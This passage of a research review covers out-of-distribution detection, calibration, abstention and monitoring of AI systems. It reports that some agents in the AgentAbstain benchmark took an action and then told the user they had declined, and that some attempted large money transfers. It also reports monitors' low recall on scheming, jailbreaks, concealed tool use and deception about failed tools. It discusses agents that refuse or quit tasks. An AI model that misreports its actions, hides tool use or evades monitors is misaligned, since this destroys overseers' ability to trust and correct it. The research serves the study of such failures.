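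In their three-dimensional toy example, familiar data has a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third, while foreign data has a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the model assigns the foreign region a total probability δ, the density at the centre of that region is about δσ/ε times the density at the familiar centre. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, the foreign centre is ten times as dense, even though only one in a million of the model's samples comes from the foreign region.

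Kamkari and colleagues' detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.063, so it ranked almost every pair of familiar and foreign images the wrong way round. Adding the dimension raised this to 0.936. Reversing the likelihood score would also have fixed this case, but it would have failed with the two datasets swapped, where likelihood alone scored 0.987. When the foreign images were celebrity faces, adding the dimension raised the AUROC only from 0.391 to 0.655. The geometric account therefore explains much of the failure, but the detector built on it is still unreliable on some foreign data.

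### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Another approach is to check whether several models that fit the training data make similar predictions for a new input. Bayesian inference uses the training data to produce a probability distribution over a model's parameters, and a prediction should average over that distribution. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for a large neural network. A "deep ensemble" approximates it by training several networks separately. Other approximations randomly switch off parts of one network, or fit a Gaussian around its trained parameters.

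The earlier example with two models, where one bit of uncertainty split into 0.47 and 0.53, follows a general formula:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information between the answer and the choice of model

Entropy is the uncertainty in a prediction, and the last term is the epistemic part.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared methods of this kind on increasingly corrupted images. As the corruption grew, calibration got worse for every method, but least for ensembles. This advantage applies to images whose correct label is still among the model's options.

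Li and colleagues tested their objection to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, which is that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They took a network trained on ImageNet and applied a Bayesian approximation only to its last layer, which had to sort images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. OOD detection got worse with more training data, approaching the performance of a single ordinary model. This supports their argument, but the experiment kept the network's features fixed, so it did not test the disagreement that can arise when separately trained networks learn different features.

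### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

That experiment is part of a wider case against OOD detection. Li and colleagues argue that a detector built on a classifier can detect that the classifier is uncertain or that its internal features look unusual, but that neither is the same as the input coming from a different source.

The standard way to measure unusual features is the Mahalanobis distance. For each class, one computes the average feature vector μ of the training examples. The distance of a new input with features z is

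(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar examples already vary a lot. The input's strangeness is its distance to the nearest class.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features overlapped. Where they overlap, no formula based on those features can separate the two animals.

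To find out how common this is outside toy examples, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from foreign images using the features of larger models. The classifier had labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. On a hard test, its error was over 5% even with features from the largest model, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images. Existing detectors did considerably worse, largely because they also measured distance along irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

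Confidence scores also failed to screen out many out-of-distribution images. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that let through 95% of in-distribution images, over 60% of out-of-distribution images also passed, on average across 14 models.

Training a model on examples of foreign inputs can help it detect them, but this works best when one can guess what will turn up. Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third class, "other", and trained it on cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In a separate test, they trained a model to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, where a right answer was still possible.

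One can reply that safety requires catching likely errors, whether or not the input is new. If a classifier correctly labels a blurry photo, an alarm only wastes someone's time. If it is unsure how to label an ordinary photo of a desk with a keyboard on it, low confidence is appropriate. The MSP looks better by this standard. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on handwritten digits. The weblog result also seems less serious, because that test penalised high confidence even on words the model had labelled correctly.

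But those error-detection scores are for familiar inputs. When an image belongs to a class that the model has no label for, any answer is an error, so detecting errors requires detecting novelty. The reply works for ambiguous pictures and mild distortions, but not for a dog that the model confidently calls a cat.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Unlike a classifier, whose error is a wrong label, an agent can keep acting on its mistake. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points.

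During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To test what it had learned to pursue, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its goal seems to have been "move right" rather than "reach the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward produced its highest values just before the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them.

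More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and showed that the original agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Agents they trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went for it wherever it was.

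This is encouraging, but the designers knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require designers to know in advance which levels distinguish the two goals. It still assumes that such levels are available for training and that their rewards are correct. If every level available before deployment fits both goals, the agent needs another approach, such as asking for help.

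### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the coin-ignoring agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. In one set of tests, the first agent asked for help whenever it was uncertain enough about which action to take, for example when the probability of its top action fell below a threshold. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

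The agent always did better when it could ask for help than when it never asked. But it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It mostly asked after it had already made its mistake, when it had reached the far wall and the level hadn't ended.

The researchers next tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a single point and rates observations as more unusual the farther they fall from it. Applied to the agent's internal features, it did better than the uncertainty scores but only matched a baseline that chose randomly at each step whether to ask for help. Its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

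To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two policies for requesting help. Both did far better than every other method, though training on the test levels would be unrealistic in deployment. The policy that received the game's image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the original agent's internal features requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was.

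Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a policy that does well by asking for help near ledges may gain little from using a faint trace of the coin, but it fits with Shah and colleagues' invisible-coin test. This is also another case of the dog-and-cat problem. The agent never needed the coin to earn its reward, so a detector that relies on the agent's features may have nothing to detect.

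Ensembles haven't solved the problem either. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested them in a version of CoinRun with lava, and on new levels they performed about as well as a single agent. One difficulty was that the agent falls into the lava a few steps after a bad jump, when it can no longer save itself.

Pavel Czempin, Tu Trinh and colleagues studied asking for help again in 2026. Plaut, a co-author, summarises the study. This time, once the agent asked for help, the expert took over for the rest of the level. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. The MSP did somewhat better, as did asking with a fixed probability on every step, which had been the random baseline in 2024.

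Giving the agent a chance to ask on every step works here because the longer it goes without finding the coin, the more likely it is to have asked. This has little to do with recognising anything unfamiliar. Plaut points out that the method depends on the wrong goal being harmless, since running to the wall in CoinRun only wastes time. He suggests a harder version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

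## Tests of language models and their agents

Laboratory tests of OOD detectors rely on knowing what the training data contained. A researcher who trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks can be sure that dogs are new to it. Researchers can rarely be this sure with large language models. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training text is often secret, and that even public collections are too large for researchers to compute the averages many detectors need. Most researchers therefore test whether a model can detect that its answer is probably wrong, without determining whether the question was new. Plaut considers uncertainty a useful proxy for distribution shift when nobody can measure the shift directly.

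Detecting out-of-distribution inputs overlaps with detecting a language model's "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods. A classifier that calls an aeroplane a dog makes a similar mistake. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treated each token as a classification among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They measured how far the model's internal features were from the point where a different token would have scored highest, and averaged this distance over the response. On commonsense questions given to a small Llama model, this average separated right responses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a standard confidence score. But a model can also be confidently wrong about something familiar, for example when it repeats a misconception common in its training text.

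### Are language models calibrated?

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a "base model" that predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Some researchers have reported that language models are well calibrated, and others that they are overconfident. Plaut traces this disagreement to the two stages of training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated, that calibration improved with ability, and that models could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

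Base models can be well calibrated on open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2026) estimates a model's confidence by sampling several answers to an open-ended question and counting how many have the same meaning. By this measure, base models are well calibrated on a range of questions, although they are pretrained only to predict the next token.

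*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) provides the broadest evidence for chat models. They gave 15 models questions from five multiple-choice datasets and recorded the MSP for the letter each model chose. Most models gave MSPs above 95% even when they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07). The Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than the Llama 3.0 models at about the same accuracy, so details of training may matter more than ability.

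As with image classifiers, overconfident scores can still help to separate right answers from wrong ones. An earlier version of the paper, with 14 models, gives the AUROC for each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
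| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, despite exceptions such as SOLAR. Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but doesn't erase it. They needed only 20 labelled questions to choose an MSP threshold below which a model should abstain. Abstaining this way improved scores when a wrong answer lost one or two points.

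This method requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Plaut and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini for this reason. The method is also harder to apply to long answers, where no single token contains the answer.

### Why models guess

In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a user asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper's explanation of such errors covers both pretraining and what happens afterwards.

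The first part shows that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, with the false ones drawn at random from a set of N. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/N. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share m of the false statements. Their combined probability is then more than m, so the model generates falsehoods at least that often. But these mistakes add only m/2 to its error rate on the test, because false statements make up only half of it. A similar argument covers true statements that the model wrongly rejects. Together they give

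rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − small corrections

One correction is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The other is small when the model is calibrated in a certain sense, which the paper argues is normal after pretraining. So good calibration doesn't prevent a base model from hallucinating. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. It could avoid this by always saying "I don't know", but then it would be a poor model of its training text.

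Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, model A answers "I don't know", while model B guesses and gets six right. Under ordinary scoring, A gets 70 points and B gets 76. If three points are deducted for each wrong answer, A still gets 70, but B gets 76 − 72 = 4. The paper argues that the main benchmarks need such penalties, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

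In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this account. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model. The first received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a mistake or an abstention, while the second lost points for mistakes. On trivia questions with a penalty for errors, the second version averaged 0.03 points per question and the first about −0.13, worse than the 0 it would have earned by never answering. The comparison favours the second version because the test used the same scoring rule as its training, but it shows that the reward affects how much a model guesses.

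### Getting models to abstain

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should often decline to answer, such as those with false premises or missing context. According to *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's main finding is that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solves the problem of knowing when to decline.

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to abstain, but the wording of the instruction matters. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts. Telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions it answered from 97% to 29%, and its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 53% to 22%. But when the researchers made the model guess on the questions it had declined, they found it had withheld more than half of the answers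 it would have got right.

They then told the model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and added principles about honesty. The model now answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its right answers, though 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. For GPT-5 mini, a simple cutoff on the model's stated confidence did slightly better at the same share of questions answered, but the full prompt did better on average across three models.

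Developers can also train a model to abstain. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this scheme according to how hard each question is for the model. It samples eight responses to each question and calculates the share p of attempted answers that are right. It then adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining, which encourages abstention when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. This beat the fixed scheme on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 test sets, a small advantage that comes from a single training run.

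Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with a separate "selector", which leaves the answering model unchanged and learns to predict whether each answer is right. The system shows an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds a threshold. The baseline was a filter based on the original model's own assessment of each answer.

| Method | Trivia questions answered | Wrong among those answers |
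|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% |
| Filter using the model's own assessment | 20% | 23% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and was wrong less often. Changing the answering model's reward and training procedure gave no consistent gain. One difficulty is that this training compares each response with the average of other responses to the same question. A right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65 with a 65% threshold, compared with 0.15 and −0.85 with an 85% threshold. The difference between right and wrong is 1 in both cases, so if none of the sampled responses abstains, the model gets no signal about how heavily errors are penalized.

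The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still ranked answers better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.65. But Terven and colleagues had used trivia questions to convert its scores into probabilities, and those probabilities were too high for NQ-Open. At a threshold of 65%, at most 35% of the answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. Always abstaining would have scored higher. Strict automatic grading explains some of this, but correcting a sample of the grades still left the score slightly below zero. The selector was therefore overconfident under distribution shift, like the models whose mistakes it was meant to catch.

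Models also differ widely in how readily they admit ignorance. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models about invented entities, events after their training, obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale that combines restraint, avoidance of false claims, and calibration. Nearly all of them did almost perfectly when the document contained the necessary information. The models were expected not to know the answer to any of the questions, so the restraint scores don't show whether a model also declines easy questions.

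### Agents that may quit

A language-model agent can use tools to send email or move money, so its mistakes may be irreversible. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become safer if they can quit. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a simulator in which a language model imitates the tools. The task instructions are harmless but leave out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a building. Another model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

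Merely telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them that they must quit in specific circumstances, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied a lot between models:

| Model | Safety before | Safety with detailed instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
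| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The experiment had no control group that was told to be careful but not told about quitting. Plaut, a co-author, acknowledges that part of the gain may come from the safety warning, and the results suggest that it does. GPT-5's safety score rose by 0.33, but it quit only 12% of tasks. Quitting could explain the whole increase only if almost every quit raised a task's score from 0 to 3. Helpfulness fell only slightly, but every task was designed to go wrong, so the test couldn't measure how often these agents would abandon ordinary work.

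AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, tests agents on paired versions of each task. The agent should act in one version, and a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, an agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in the altered version the official registry lists the approved draft as 2025. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between acting and refusing at random scores at most 25%.

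Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the 263 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. On average, models handled 81% of the ordinary tasks correctly but 59% of the altered ones. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources conflicted. They were no more likely to abstain correctly when a task involved changing something than when it only asked for information.

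When a problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain happened after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether the requested replacement was possible. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have abstained, an agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

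These models all date from before June 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones, but greater ability may not make a model better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, the MSPs of more accurate models were better at predicting errors. A model may have useful information about its uncertainty without acting on it.

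### Monitoring for unfamiliar failures

A developer can also use a separate monitor to check an assistant's conversations. Such monitors often include a safety classifier, a model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, which may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured this with a benchmark called MOOD. Because the training data of existing classifiers was unknown, they trained their own on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set. The underlying models had probably been pretrained on similar material, but without safety labels.

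They then added OOD detectors to the classifier. One used the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's internal features from those of familiar safe conversations. Another used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The monitor added a weighted detector score to the classifier's score and flagged conversations above a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each version caught:

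| Unfamiliar failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
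| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The paper reports that using both detectors together raised average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, from 39% to 46%. But those averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the classifier caught alone. For the seven unfamiliar kinds, average recall rose from 31% to 39%. An ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than a single one because its members made very similar predictions.

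None of the versions in the table caught even 10% of the last three kinds. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a short lie about a failed tool call has little effect on it. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the classifier's internal features, which can blur distinctions that its training didn't require, as happened with the cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the remaining one. The more diverse training data clearly helped with concealed tool use and scheming, but helped little with most of the others.

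The 1% false positive rate also applies only to familiar conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added. Replacing that distance with perplexity reduced the figure to 10.9% and lowered average recall on the paper's measure only slightly, from 45% to 43%.

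Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the Mahalanobis version's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing recall. This fix takes little effort once someone has checked that the flagged conversations are harmless, but developers would have to repeat it for each new kind of harmless input.
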